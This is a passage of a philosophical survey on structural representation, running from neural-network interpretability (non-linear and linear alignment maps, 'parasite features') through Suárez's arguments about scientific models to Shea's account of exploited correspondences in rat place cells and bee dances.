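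Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps in practice. On a version of the matching task, linear maps became less accurate in the network's third layer, which might suggest that the information is harder to extract there. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

Their second task used Pythia, a family of language models. The model is given a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar", followed by "Kristi gave it to", and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and did so perfectly when the weights were random. This resembles scrambling the adding machine's display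 and still getting the right products. The network contributes very little to the alignment, so the alignment can't be evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

Researchers may miss what a network stores non-linearly if they allow only linear maps, but they will find whatever they look for if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. In their largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's performance did, so they were inclined to trust linear maps there. They admit they can't justify this formally and recommend deciding case by case.

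### Replies

Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem as a stronger form of Putnam's argument about the stone. Many philosophers had hoped to block that argument by requiring a system's parts to affect one another as the parts of the computation do, including under conditions that never arise. The related counterfactual account of computation already had a reputation for counting too many systems as computing. Campbell and Yang (2019), in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, report that people usually take it to imply that every deterministic system computes some function. According to the new theorem, a network implements every algorithm for its task even with the causal requirements in place.

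Geiger and colleagues accept this result. If implementing an algorithm means that we could in principle use it to control the system, then the network does implement all of them. But they deny that every such claim explains much. Suppose a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, we can predict success with shapes and arrows too, as long as the child can tell "up" from "down". An interpretation fitted only to the observed cases gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues think interpretations that use states "native to how the system works" are more likely to support such predictions, and that this may be part of the case for linear maps.

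Some evidence supports this emphasis on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, accuracy was low. Still, an interpretation can extend to new cases without being direct. Someone who reads an adding machine as a multiplier by multiplying the entries themselves will get the right product for every new pair of numbers, but this reading doesn't help them predict the display. The test must therefore be whether an interpretation helps predict what the system does when left alone. An alignment with a random network fails this test because the network can't do the task.

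The most recent reply undermines the assumption that linear maps are safe. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with an algorithm that no competent model of English would follow, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". A model may well have one direction in its activations that separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another that pushes it towards a singular or a plural verb. A linear map can connect these directions even though the model itself does not. Swapping the supposed variable between sentences then moves the activations along the verb direction, and the model behaves as if gender controlled the verb.

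They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two directions exist and the sentences are far enough apart along the first one. The proof depends partly on amplifying a small difference until it is large enough to change the output. One could forbid such amplification, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does by defining representations using linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. But rotations don't lengthen vectors either, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter assumptions.

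Their experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These produced the false link between gender and verbs in a Pythia model. They also found a more plausible feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy. The proposed algorithm has a variable for carrying a one. Changing this variable should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and with the right map it usually did. However, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the two directions could be aligned.

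Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed both directions from the model's activations. Accuracy at addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random directions left it at 99.1 per cent on average. This doesn't quite prove that the model never used the two directions, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But it is strong evidence that the model doesn't need them to add, even though a map with only two dimensions to adjust could control the answer through them.

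## Whether shared structure is necessary or sufficient for representation

A vehicle and a possible target could share a structure by coincidence, even if someone chose the relevant relations in advance and the interpretation doesn't itself create the match. Mauricio Suárez argued in 2003 that shared structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for one thing to represent another, and much of the later debate about scientific models responds to his arguments.

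The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames the problem as finding a necessary and sufficient condition for "S is a scientific representation of T." Suárez considered two simple answers, that S is similar to T and that S has a structure isomorphic to T's. Suárez objected to both as attempts to "radically naturalise" representation, that is, to explain it without essential reference to anyone's purposes or intentions. Hardly anyone has defended either answer without adding further conditions. Ronald Giere, the philosopher most closely associated with similarity, holds that representation also involves the scientists who do the representing.

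Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, sums up the case as five arguments. He distinguishes the means of representation, which people use to reason about a target, from its constituents, which make a vehicle a representation. The argument from variety concerns means, and the other four concern constituents.

### Several ways to reason about a bridge

An engineer can study a planned bridge with a scale model or with a drawing. Suárez thinks that an engineer who uses the model relies on its similarity to the bridge, since both are physical objects with many properties in common. An engineer who uses the drawing relies instead on isomorphism, since the drawing shares only the bridge's geometry. A physicist who predicts a particle's behaviour from an equation seems to rely on neither relation. Suárez concludes that no single relation covers all the means of representation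 in science.

Chakravartty replies that isomorphism is a kind of similarity, so the variety may be superficial. If a bridge is 500 metres long and 100 metres high, a good model and a good drawing of it will both be five times as long as they are high, and an engineer can read the same ratio off either. The reply works for bridges, but it makes "similarity" very broad, because it doesn't specify which properties the two things share. The argument from variety is also the least damaging of the five, because people might reason about targets in many ways even if a single relation made all their vehicles representations.

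### Portraits of a pope

Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X represents the Pope, but it doesn't represent itself, and the Pope doesn't represent it. Francis Bacon later painted a variation that, according to Suárez, represents Velázquez's painting but not the Pope. Representation is therefore not reflexive, symmetric or transitive. Isomorphism is all three, because every structure is isomorphic to itself, every isomorphism has an inverse, and composing two isomorphisms gives another.

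The claim is only that representation need not have these properties. A thing can represent itself, but one thing that doesn't is enough for the argument. The Bacon example is open to doubt because many people would say that his painting does represent the Pope. Suárez's example of a drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge is better. The drawing represents the bridge, and the bridge can serve as an emblem of Edinburgh, but the drawing doesn't thereby represent Edinburgh.

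Replacing isomorphism with homomorphism removes the symmetry. For example, suppose a family consists of a grandmother of 70, her daughter of 40 and her grandson of 10. Mapping each person to their age is a homomorphism that takes "is a parent of" to "is greater than". There is no homomorphism from the ages back to the family, because 70 is greater than both other numbers and 40 is greater than 10, but nobody in the family is a parent of both the others. Homomorphism is still reflexive and transitive, though, so using a weaker map can't answer the whole objection.

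Bartels answers the logical argument by saying that homomorphism determines only what a vehicle could represent, and that an intention or a causal link picks out the actual target. Velázquez's portrait has the right structure to represent itself, but he didn't paint it for that purpose. This seems to answer the argument completely, though it means giving up the idea that shared structure is sufficient for representation.

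### Wrong targets and wrong values

Suárez's argument from misrepresentation covers two kinds of mistake. In the first, which he calls mistargeting, someone takes a vehicle to represent the wrong thing. Suppose a gallery visitor sees a portrait of Innocent X and takes it for a portrait of a friend who looks just like him. The visitor is mistaken, but if similarity were sufficient for representation, the painting would represent the friend and the visitor would be right.

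The second kind is inaccuracy. Suárez accepts that a similarity theory can handle omissions, as when a physicist ignores friction, because the model and the target still share other properties. He thinks it has more trouble with wrong values. A Newtonian model of the solar system correctly includes planets with orbits, but Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the model predicts. We can't determine from similarity alone whether that is close enough.

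Giere suggested that margins of error can specify how similar a model has to be. Chakravartty likewise points out that two planets with nearly equal masses share the exact property of having a mass within some small amount of a given value. But someone still has to choose the margin, and the right choice depends on the purpose. An error of 43 arcseconds doesn't matter to a person looking for Mercury with binoculars, but it mattered to physicists comparing Newton's theory with Einstein's. A similarity theory can therefore allow for wrong values if it takes account of purposes, but the theories Suárez attacked were trying to avoid this.

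Newton da Costa and Steven French proposed partial isomorphism to allow for imperfect fit. For each relation, we sort the pairs of items into those that stand in the relation, those that don't, and those we leave undecided. A partial isomorphism is a one-to-one map between two structures that matches pairs in the first group with pairs in the first group, and pairs in the second with pairs in the second. This suits a model that physicists are still exploring. In the billiard-ball model of a gas, for example, the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished properties the balls and molecules share, properties only the balls have, and a "neutral" group that nobody has yet assigned to either.

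Partial isomorphism works less well for plain mistakes. On the street map with the misplaced bridge, the bridge is definitely north of the church, and in the town it definitely isn't. We could get a match by treating that pair as undecided, but the map does specify how the two are related. If we could exempt any pair after finding that it doesn't fit, every map would match. Callender and Cohen, in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, count French's proposal among the "pretty desperate measures" philosophers have taken to deal with misrepresentation.

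### Representing without resembling

Suárez argues that similarity isn't necessary for representation. He points out that Picasso's *Guernica* has no obvious relevant similarity to the things it represents, and that an equation's ink on a page is nothing like the motion of a particle. Requiring only some shared property would be trivial, since any two things share one. If only relevant similarities count, we need to explain what makes a similarity relevant, and it would be circular to say that the relevant respects are those in which the vehicle represents the target.

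Most scientific work can avoid the circle, because the research question usually determines which respects are relevant before anyone builds a model. An ecologist who wants to know how many hares there will be next spring needs a model that predicts that number accurately, even if it omits other features of hares, such as their fur. A theory of scientific representation also doesn't have to explain how *Guernica* represents, which can be left to theorists of art.

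Chakravartty distinguishes an equation's written marks from its content. A reader who knows the mathematics can understand an equation as describing trajectories through a space of possible states, and these trajectories may well share features with the states of a particle. Chakravartty adds that without some similarity, it would be hard to explain why people can use a representation successfully. Even a model whose inner workings resemble nothing in the target has to get some of the target's values right, or nobody would use it.

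This argument is strong for successful representation but weaker for representation in general, because a match between content and target is what we ordinarily call accuracy. Thomson's model was still a model of atoms, even though atoms don't match its content. Chakravartty partly allows for this by saying that readers who think a decision is enough to establish representation may take his claim to be only about successful or accurate representation.

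In *The structural view of representation*, Ghins treats representing as an action that can succeed or fail, and only success requires transferring structure from the target to the vehicle. His example is an astronomer's table of orbital periods, with 224.7 days for Venus and 686.98 for Mars. The target structure consists of the periods, not the planets, ordered by the relation "smaller than". If a printer swapped the two figures, the order of the numbers would no longer match the order of the periods. Ghins could then say that someone had tried to represent the periods and failed. Others would call the result a table of those periods with a misprint. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "represent", because both sides can agree about what the table is for and what is wrong with it.

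### Matches that represent nothing

The argument from non-sufficiency requires only an example of shared structure without representation. Nelson Goodman's example was twins, who resemble each other although neither represents the other. Wind and waves could leave marks on a beach that match somebody's face without representing it. Suárez mentions a spiral staircase, which a teacher might use to represent either a spring or a molecule of DNA. Most spiral staircases represent neither, although they have the same shape as the teacher's.

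Bartels can accept all of these cases as merely potential representations. Pero and Suárez illustrate the theory with one vehicle and four possible targets, which we can think of as a street plan and four towns. The plan fits Ashby and Barton, which have the same layout, but not Corley or Denby. It represents Ashby correctly if the surveyor drew it as a plan of Ashby, and it misrepresents Corley if the surveyor drew it as a plan of Corley. It doesn't represent Denby in either case. Bartels thus separates misrepresentation from failure to represent, whereas Cummins's 1989 theory treated the difference between them as one of degree.

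The plan fits Corley no better than Denby, which supports Pero and Suárez's reply that the mechanism alone fixes the target. They add that structure does not help identify mistargeting. If a visitor to Barton mistakes a plan of Ashby for a plan of Barton, the visitor has the wrong target, but nothing in the layout of either town shows this. The plan will work well in Barton, so the mistake is hard to notice. But neither point conflicts with Bartels's view that structure fixes what a vehicle could represent correctly.

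### Can a homomorphism allow for inaccuracy?

Pero and Suárez also have a formal argument, based on their three kinds of inaccuracy: abstraction, pretence and simulation. An ordinary homomorphism requires a relation's counterpart to hold in the model whenever the relation holds in the target. This excludes abstraction, and therefore simulation, but allows pretence. Bartels's stricter definition also requires the converse, which excludes pretence, and requires every item in the model to be the image of something in the target.

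Bartels relaxes these conditions for imperfect representations, including those in which several items in the target share an image. Suppose a family includes twin sisters of 50, one of whom has a son of 20. If we map everyone to their age, 50 is greater than 20, but only one of the twins is the son's parent. The strict condition therefore fails, but the relaxed condition holds because at least one pair of people with those ages are parent and child.

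| Type of map | Abstraction | Pretence | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary homomorphism | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Bartels's homomorphism | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Bartels's homomorphism, relaxed as above | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |

To allow for abstraction, Bartels doesn't require the map to preserve every relation in the target, and he admits that in the extreme case no content would be left. Pero and Suárez reply that this isn't a weaker condition on the map, since it allows anything. They conclude that even the weakest structural map is too strong a requirement, because most models, perhaps all, involve abstraction.

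The argument defeats the claim that a model represents only what it is homomorphic to. It is much less effective against Bartels's claim about potential representation. The billiard-ball model has nothing that corresponds to the free expansion of a gas, so no homomorphism maps the gas, with that property included, to the model. On Bartels's theory, the model therefore misrepresents the gas, which is the right result. His theory doesn't require a homomorphism between an inaccurate model and its actual target, and it may have been a mistake to look for one.

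Bartels's weaker claim has other problems, though. It doesn't allow for degrees of inaccuracy, because a plan with one misplaced street fails to fit the town just as a plan with fifty does. Checking the relations one at a time, as Swoyer's definition allows, would help. A more serious problem is that fitting a class of structures gives a plan very little content. We learn from the fit only that the plan could correctly represent anything laid out in this way. To learn that the bridge is north of the church, we also have to know which mark stands for the bridge and which for the church.

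### Accounts that begin with a user

On Suárez's own proposal, the inferential conception, A represents B only if two conditions hold. First, A must have what Suárez calls representational force directed at B, meaning that it leads a competent and informed user to think of B. People's intended uses give A this force. Second, A must allow such a user to draw specific inferences about B that an arbitrary sign for B wouldn't support equally well. Suárez considers these conditions necessary and doesn't think that any general set of sufficient conditions exists.

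The conception avoids the five arguments largely by requiring less. It doesn't require any particular means of inference, and it lets a vehicle direct us to its target without directing us to itself. It also allows for inaccuracy, because correct reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. For example, a sensible person who sees a photograph of Suárez waving a Union Jack at a royal parade might wrongly infer that he is British.

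Another of Suárez's examples is harder to explain without structure. Suppose a sheet of paper stands for the sea and two pens stand for ships. We can move the pens to work out that the ships' paths may cross and that the ships may collide. We can't work out any of this if the pens stand for the sea and the paper for the ships. Suárez rightly says that this second arrangement is less informative, and a structural account can explain why. The positions of two pens on a sheet can correspond to the positions of two ships on the sea, but when one sheet stands for both ships, they aren't represented by separate objects whose distance apart could correspond to theirs.

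In *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, Contessa objects that Suárez makes our ability to reason with models seem mysterious. Contessa explains this ability by interpretation. A vehicle represents a target for a user when the user interprets the vehicle in terms of the target, in a way that would let them draw valid inferences from one to the other. Contessa calls a map of the London Underground an epistemic representation of the network because its users can draw such inferences, even if a particular user never draws any. The Underground's logo denotes the network, but nobody can use it to plan a journey.

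Here, an inference is valid if the user's interpretation of the vehicle permits it, and sound if its conclusion is also true of the target. No line joins Euston and Oxford Circus on a 1930s map of the London Underground, so under the standard interpretation a passenger can validly infer that no direct train runs between them. That inference is unsound today because the Victoria line now connects them. The old map is still an epistemic representation of today's network, though only a partly faithful one. A map could be completely unfaithful, supporting no sound inferences, and still represent the network for its users.

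Contessa's distinction also solves a problem for Swoyer's definition. Under that definition, a physicist who wrongly believes that the billiard-ball model is reliable about viscosity seemed to have specified a map that doesn't exist, and so to have no representation of the gas. On Contessa's account, the physicist's conclusions about viscosity are valid because the physicist's interpretation permits them, but unsound because the gas lacks the corresponding relations. Users may draw conclusions based on the relations they take the vehicle to preserve, but they can rely on those conclusions only where the vehicle does preserve those relations.

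Callender and Cohen think that even this is more than representation requires. They compare scientific models to the lanterns in the story of Paul Revere, where one lantern in a church tower meant that the British were coming by land and two meant that they were coming by sea. The lanterns represented the route because Revere and his friend had agreed that they would. On this view, models also represent because of what people intend and believe. Shared structure may make a model more useful or accurate, but it doesn't make the model a representation.

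Suárez would object that pure stipulation doesn't give us a *scientific* representation. We can declare that the drawing of the Forth Bridge stands for Edinburgh, but we can't learn anything about Edinburgh's streets from it. Callender and Cohen could agree, but reply that the drawing is still a representation of the city, though a useless one. They distinguish what makes something a representation from what makes it a good one, and think other philosophers have often confused the two.

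Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, go further than Suárez in the other direction. They want to explain representation by inference alone, without presupposing denotation, representational force or a structural map. On their account, a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. They illustrate what justification involves with the Lotka–Volterra equations:

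dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy.

If α = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, then x and y stay constant at x = 25 and y = 10. For other positive starting values they rise and fall in cycles. Nothing about animals follows from this mathematics alone. To draw conclusions about an ecosystem, ecologists have to interpret x as the number of prey, y as the number of predators, and the constants as rates of growth, predation and death. They also have to choose a way of measuring these quantities, derive a result correctly, and make sure that no other known fact, such as an outbreak of disease among the prey, defeats the conclusion.

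This is a more detailed picture of scientific practice than Suárez gives. It needs no special relation between model and target, because ecologists use language to say what x stands for. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord see no circularity in this, because they are explaining how models represent, not how language does. The "if and only if" is harder to accept. It seems to imply that a thoroughly discredited model of the planets no longer represents them, because nobody can use it to justify a conclusion about the planets. Contessa's account avoids this result by requiring only valid inferences.

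### Two camps, two questions

Chakravartty thinks structural accounts and accounts based on use only seem to conflict, because we need both. Accounts based on use describe what people do with representations, and structural accounts explain why it works. A passenger reaches the right station partly because she knows how to read the map and partly because the lines on it connect the stations in the same order as the tracks do.

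This settles much of the dispute about science, if we drop the claim that every representation requires similarity. Suárez's arguments then show that something other than structure must determine a model's target, and Chakravartty's arguments show that structure helps to explain the model's success. Philosophers still disagree about whether a completely unsuccessful use of a model counts as representing, and the answer may depend on which of several ordinary senses of "represent" we mean.

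### States that nobody reads

None of this applies easily to states inside a brain or neural network. A scientist draws conclusions from a model by looking at it and knowing what its parts stand for. Nobody looks at a brain state in this way, not even the person whose brain it is.

Stipulation can't explain how internal states represent. On Callender and Cohen's view, a salt shaker represents Madagascar because of someone's mental state. That state can't get its own content from a further stipulation, because stipulating takes a mental state, whose content would need explaining in the same way. Callender and Cohen acknowledge that mental states need a separate theory, and describe providing one as a "hefty one-time fee". An account of scientific models can leave that theory to philosophers of mind, but an account of internal states has to supply it.

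Contessa's account applies to a network's hidden layer, but it only explains how the layer can represent something for a researcher. A researcher who has trained a probe can interpret the activations and use them to draw conclusions about, say, the grammar of the input. The activations are then an epistemic representation *for the researcher*. But the network processed its inputs in the same way before anyone trained a probe, so the researcher's interpretation can't explain what the activations do for the network, or whether they represent anything for it. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord's account has a similar limit, because it relies on a scientific community to interpret the variables, and there is no such community within a network.

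Some parts of these accounts don't depend on a reader. Suárez's second condition is that a vehicle has the internal structure to support correct inferences, which he says doesn't depend on any agent's existence. His first condition does need agents, because a vehicle gets its force from how they use it. For Bartels, a causal mechanism can fix the target instead, and for Cummins, the target is fixed by parts of the system whose function is to represent particular things. If a structural representation is a mechanism that uses a correspondence, as in the definition Artiga examines, the mechanism takes the place of the scientist. "Uses" then has to describe something the mechanism can do without understanding what the vehicles stand for.

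## Structure that a system uses

In his 1996 book, Cummins describes a driverless car that gets through a maze using a slot in a card. As the car rolls forward, cogs on its rear axle pull the card past a pin, and the pin follows the slot. When the slot runs right of centre, the pin turns the wheels right. If the bends in the slot match the bends in the maze, the car reaches the end without hitting a wall, and nothing in the car has to understand the card.

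The card also shares its structure with countless other things, as Newman's objection implies, but only its match with the maze explains why the car gets through. The most common repair to structural theories builds on this difference by holding that a correspondence gives a vehicle content only if the system exploits it. Roughly, the system's own processing has to depend on the structure, and the match has to explain the system's success. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) gives perhaps the most careful version.

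Shea points out that the car never detects its location. Someone has to set the pin in the right place at the start, and the turning cogs then keep it in the right place as the car moves. If a sensor instead detected the car's location at every moment and moved the pin accordingly, the card would match the maze as well as before, but the car would no longer rely on the distances between points on the card, so it would not be exploiting the correspondence.

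### How a rat might choose a route

Shea's main example is place cells in the rat hippocampus, which O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported in 1971. Each cell fires mainly when the animal is in one particular area. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, because the rat's experience of its surroundings has built up connections between them. The cells are not physically laid out like a map, however. Artiga notes that two neighbouring cells are hardly more likely to stand for neighbouring places than any other two.

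Before a rat sets off, its place cells sometimes fire in the order they would fire along a route. Neuroscientists call this preplay. Shea supposes that the rat compares several such sequences and follows the one that finishes soonest. The philosophical argument doesn't depend on the details of this hypothesis.

In an invented example, a rat is at A and food is at T. The rat can reach the food through B or through C and D.

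| Route | Delays between cells | Total delay | Length of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, T | 20 + 30 ms | 50 ms | 100 cm |
| A, C, D, T | 20 + 25 + 25 ms | 70 ms | 140 cm |

Each millisecond of delay corresponds to 2 centimetres of ground, so the sequence that finishes first belongs to the shorter route. The delays add up as the distances do, unlike the connection strengths in the earlier example of three villages.

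### Shea's conditions

For Shea, a system succeeds when it performs a task function. An outcome must meet two requirements to count as a task function. First, the system must produce it robustly, as a rat does when it can reach T from several starting points by several routes. Second, some process must have stabilized the system's tendency to produce it. This process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival. For a machine such as the car, it can instead be deliberate design. The rat's reaching T meets both requirements if the rat keeps returning because it found food there.

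Now suppose that a structural correspondence takes each vehicle to an item in the world, so that a relation V holds between two vehicles if and only if a relation H holds between their items. The correspondence is exploitable if it meets two further conditions:

1. The system's processing is systematically sensitive to V.
2. H and the items it relates are significant to the system, given its task functions.

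The correspondence becomes an "unmediated explanatory structural correspondence", Shea's term for an exploited correspondence, if it also helps to explain how the system performs its task functions by running an algorithm on the vehicles and the relation V. In that case, when V holds between two vehicles, this represents that the relation H holds between the corresponding items. For example, when one place cell fires soon after another, this represents that the two places are close together. Which place each cell stands for is usually determined separately, by where the rat is when the cell fires. Shea offers this kind of correspondence as a sufficient condition for having content, and thinks that other states get their content by carrying information.

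In these conditions, "systematically" means that the processing treats the same relation in the same way wherever it occurs. For example, a delay of 20 milliseconds between two cells adds the same amount to a route whichever cells they are. V must also exist independently of how the system responds to the vehicles. Otherwise, a system that used a table to look up a separate response for each vehicle would qualify, because we could define a relation among the vehicles from similarities among the responses.

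"Unmediated" rules out correspondences that explain success only through something else. Suppose a lamp lights the arena so that differences in brightness between places closely follow the distances between them. The delays then match brightness as well as distance. Shea considers a case like this and says that distance would still be the better candidate, even if the delays matched brightness more exactly. Brightness could explain the rat's efficient routes only because it correlates with distance.

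The account also allows for mistakes. If someone puts up a wall between B and T overnight, the rat's cells will still fire 30 milliseconds apart, and the rat may set off along a route that is now much longer. The delay can be false of the current arena because it has its content from earlier journeys, on which the match helped the rat find food.

### Coloured neurons and distant asteroids

The conditions on V and H are separate, and a correspondence can fail either one. If the bodies of a rat's place cells differed slightly in colour, and darker cells happened to stand for places nearer the door, someone with a microscope could use the colours to draw part of a map. The rat couldn't use them because, as Shea notes, processing in the hippocampus isn't sensitive to the colour of the cells. If we dyed them all blue, the rat would choose the same routes.

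The primary visual cortex is a real but less clear case. Cells that respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field lie close together there, so the cortex contains something that looks much like a map. But researchers disagree about whether later processing uses this arrangement. Artiga describes the hypothesis that it only saves energy, since cells with overlapping functions need strong connections, and shorter connections use less energy. If so, we could move the cells around while keeping their connections, and the animal would see just as well.

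A correspondence can also fail on the target's side. Suppose a frog navigates a pond using delays between cells, as the rat does in its arena, and the delays also happen to match the distances between some asteroids, at a suitable scale. The frog's processing is sensitive to the delays, so the correspondence with the asteroids passes the test that the coloured neurons failed. But the asteroids have no bearing on whether the frog gets where it is going. The frog might miss a lily pad that had drifted, but it would be no worse off if an asteroid drifted.

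The match with the asteroids is not an exploited correspondence because the frog's success doesn't depend on the asteroids. Coincidence alone doesn't rule a match out, since Shea allows that a system can exploit one that arose by chance. For example, networks of neurons sometimes settle spontaneously into repeating cycles, and a cycle of ten steps might happen to match ten stages in the life of a perennial plant. If an animal came to use the timing of the steps to work out the timing of the stages, the match would be an exploited correspondence.

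Shea turns this into a rough test for choosing between candidate correspondences. The best candidate is the one that would most improve the system's chance of success if it became more exact, and most reduce it if it became less exact. In a 2016 experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues, people learned to change one cartoon bird into another by adjusting the length of its legs and neck. Distances between patterns in their brain scans corresponded to the birds' combined differences in leg and neck length. A closer match with leg length alone would have helped the participants less, and a closer match with the overall size of the picture would hardly have helped at all. So the combined difference is the best candidate for what the patterns represent, assuming that the brain uses the distances between them.

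### What other philosophers mean by use

Other defenders of structural representation also appeal to use, but they don't all require the same thing. Artiga cites Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie for the general requirement that a system deal successfully with a target because of the correspondence. Shea also cites them for a more ambitious idea, that the steps of a computation resemble relations in the world and get their content from that resemblance. He replies that a step isn't a representation. An adding machine goes from "2" and "3" to "5", but it doesn't represent that 2 and 3 make 5, because no state carries that information in a form that a further step could use.

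William Ramsey is more permissive about mechanisms. His central example is a toy car, much like Cummins's, with an S-shaped groove that steers it along an S-shaped road. He counts the groove as a representation even though the car is mindless. He is less clear about what determines the target. According to Morgan, Ramsey says that a rat's inner map represents its surroundings, and not some arrangement of stars in Andromeda, because the theory sets out to explain the rat's ability to find its way around. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until scientists studied rats. Shea's account avoids this problem because rats were already finding food before anyone had a theory about them.

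Paweł Gładziejewski requires more. Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* lists four features that Gładziejewski takes from ordinary maps: a structural representation resembles its target in structure, its user can exploit the resemblance, it can work when nothing connects it causally to the target, and its failures allow the user to detect errors. A toy car's groove seems to lack the last two, since it works only while the car is rolling along the road, and the car can't detect an error when it hits the kerb. The rat does better on the third, since preplay happens before the journey. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski also argue that structural similarity is causally relevant to success, meaning that changing the degree of similarity would change how well the system does, which is close to Shea's rough test.

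Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Facchin distinguishes the question of why a state is a representation at all from that of why it represents one thing instead of another. Gładziejewski's list answers the first, while Shea's conditions are meant mainly for the second. One could consistently use Shea's conditions to find out what the toy car's groove corresponds to in the relevant way, and then deny that the groove is a representation because it can't be used away from the road.

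### One set of states and many interpretations

Cummins had argued in 1989 that an appeal to function doesn't help determine what a state represents. Rival interpretations assign different contents to the same physical states, and those states have the same function under each interpretation, so we can't use their function to choose between interpretations. We can apply this argument to the rat by interpreting its place cells as standing for asteroids. The cells still fire in the same order, and the rat still takes the same route to the same food. Learning can't have selected the cells for representing places rather than asteroids, because they are the same cells under both interpretations.

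This is correct about the cells, but the two interpretations also refer to different things outside the rat. The rat got food because the short delays corresponded to short distances on the ground. If those distances had been different, the same cells would have led it to take longer routes. The distances between asteroids made no difference to its success. So an explanation of why the rat's way of choosing became established has to mention the distances on the ground, but not those between asteroids.

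Cummins could answer by reinterpreting the task as well. If we pair T with a particular asteroid, we can redescribe reaching T as reaching the asteroid, and the whole explanation of the rat's success then has a counterpart in space. But the rat never actually reaches the asteroid. Replacing the items in a causal explanation with others that stand in the same pattern preserves the isomorphism, but it doesn't generally produce another causal explanation.

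The reply is weaker when the rival correspondences are similar. On flat ground, the shortest route is usually also the quickest and the least tiring, so distance, time and effort may all help to explain why the rat's choices succeeded. Shea accepts that several correspondences may be equally explanatory, for instance ones that use slightly different measures of distance, and that the content is then indeterminate to the same degree. The reply also doesn't help much with a calculator lying in a drawer. Only its makers and users give it the task of adding numbers rather than operating on their Gödel numbers, and Cummins was content to leave such cases open.

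He makes two further complaints against theories of this type in *Interpretational Semantics*. The first, which he also makes against covariation, is that they get the explanation backwards, in this case by using success to explain why a system represents. Shea can reply that the match between delays and distances explains the success, and that it is not circular to call the match a representation for that reason. The second complaint is that a system's cognition should depend on its formal structure and not on its history. An exact copy of the rat, assembled a moment ago, would choose the same routes, but no feedback would yet have stabilized its choices. On the account as stated, its cells would seem to lack this kind of content until food had rewarded its choices a few times. Some philosophers will find that absurd, but it is less so if the purpose of ascribing content is to explain how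 a pattern of success came about, since the copy has no successes to explain.

### Does isomorphism do any work in Millikan's theory?

If function picks out the right correspondence, the correspondence itself may not contribute anything. Ruth Millikan describes isomorphism as the basic relation between a representation and what it represents, and uses function to account for error. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that isomorphism is far too easy to find to play this role. *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (Shea 2013) defends her theory against this objection by arguing that the theory doesn't need isomorphism.

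The argument uses a simplified version of the honeybee's dance, in which the number of waggles indicates how far away the nectar is. The table gives two possible codes.

| Waggles | Regular code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

In the regular code, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. The scrambled code follows no such rule, but it is also an isomorphism if any relation among the distances counts. The regular code is the right one because bees who see three waggles fly 100 metres, and doing so has helped bees survive when there was nectar there. If they had flown 60 metres instead, and the dancers had danced accordingly, the scrambled code would have given the dances their content. Shea concludes that the function alone determines the content, because any theory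 that assigns a different distance to each dance will produce an isomorphism as a by-product.

Millikan could reply that a mapping rule belongs in the explanation of the bees' success, because they found nectar when the dances fitted the rule. Shea answers that a natural regularity linking dances to nectar explains the success, and that the mathematical function explains nothing. The disagreement may be partly verbal, since Millikan presumably never thought that an abstract function helped the bees.

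Her better reply appeals to what she calls productivity. Even if no bee has ever danced six waggles, that dance means 50 metres under the regular code but has no content under the scrambled one. Shea agrees, but attributes this to the mechanism, which works the same way for every number of waggles and so extends to new ones.

Shea also denies that the bees exploit the structure of the regular code. Each bee follows one dance and flies off, without comparing it with any other dance. Someone who measures two routes on a map of Oxford and takes the shorter one does rely on a relation between marks. In the 2018 book, Shea therefore distinguishes an organised system of signs, like the dances, from a structural representation, whose parts work together on a single occasion. Millikan had located the important structure in the relations between the members of a whole system of signs, but Shea thinks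 that whatever uses the signs usually doesn't use those relations.

This is open to some doubt. A bee that mistakes three waggles for two will fly 100 metres instead of 150 under the regular code, but 60 metres instead of 300 under the scrambled one. If bees sometimes miscount, the regular code is better for them, even if the dancers are equally reliable under both. Shea recognises this advantage and attributes it to organisation. So the bees' success can depend on how relations among dances match relations among distances, although no bee is sensitive to the relations among dances. Sensitivity and success are therefore separate tests, and the dance seems to pass only the test of success.

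### A row of thermometers

Ramsey's second reason for caring about structural representations was that he thought they were genuine representations, unlike mere detectors, which respond reliably to some condition. An infrared sensor on a tap starts the water when it detects a hand, but a handle also starts the water when a hand turns it, and nobody thinks the handle represents anything.

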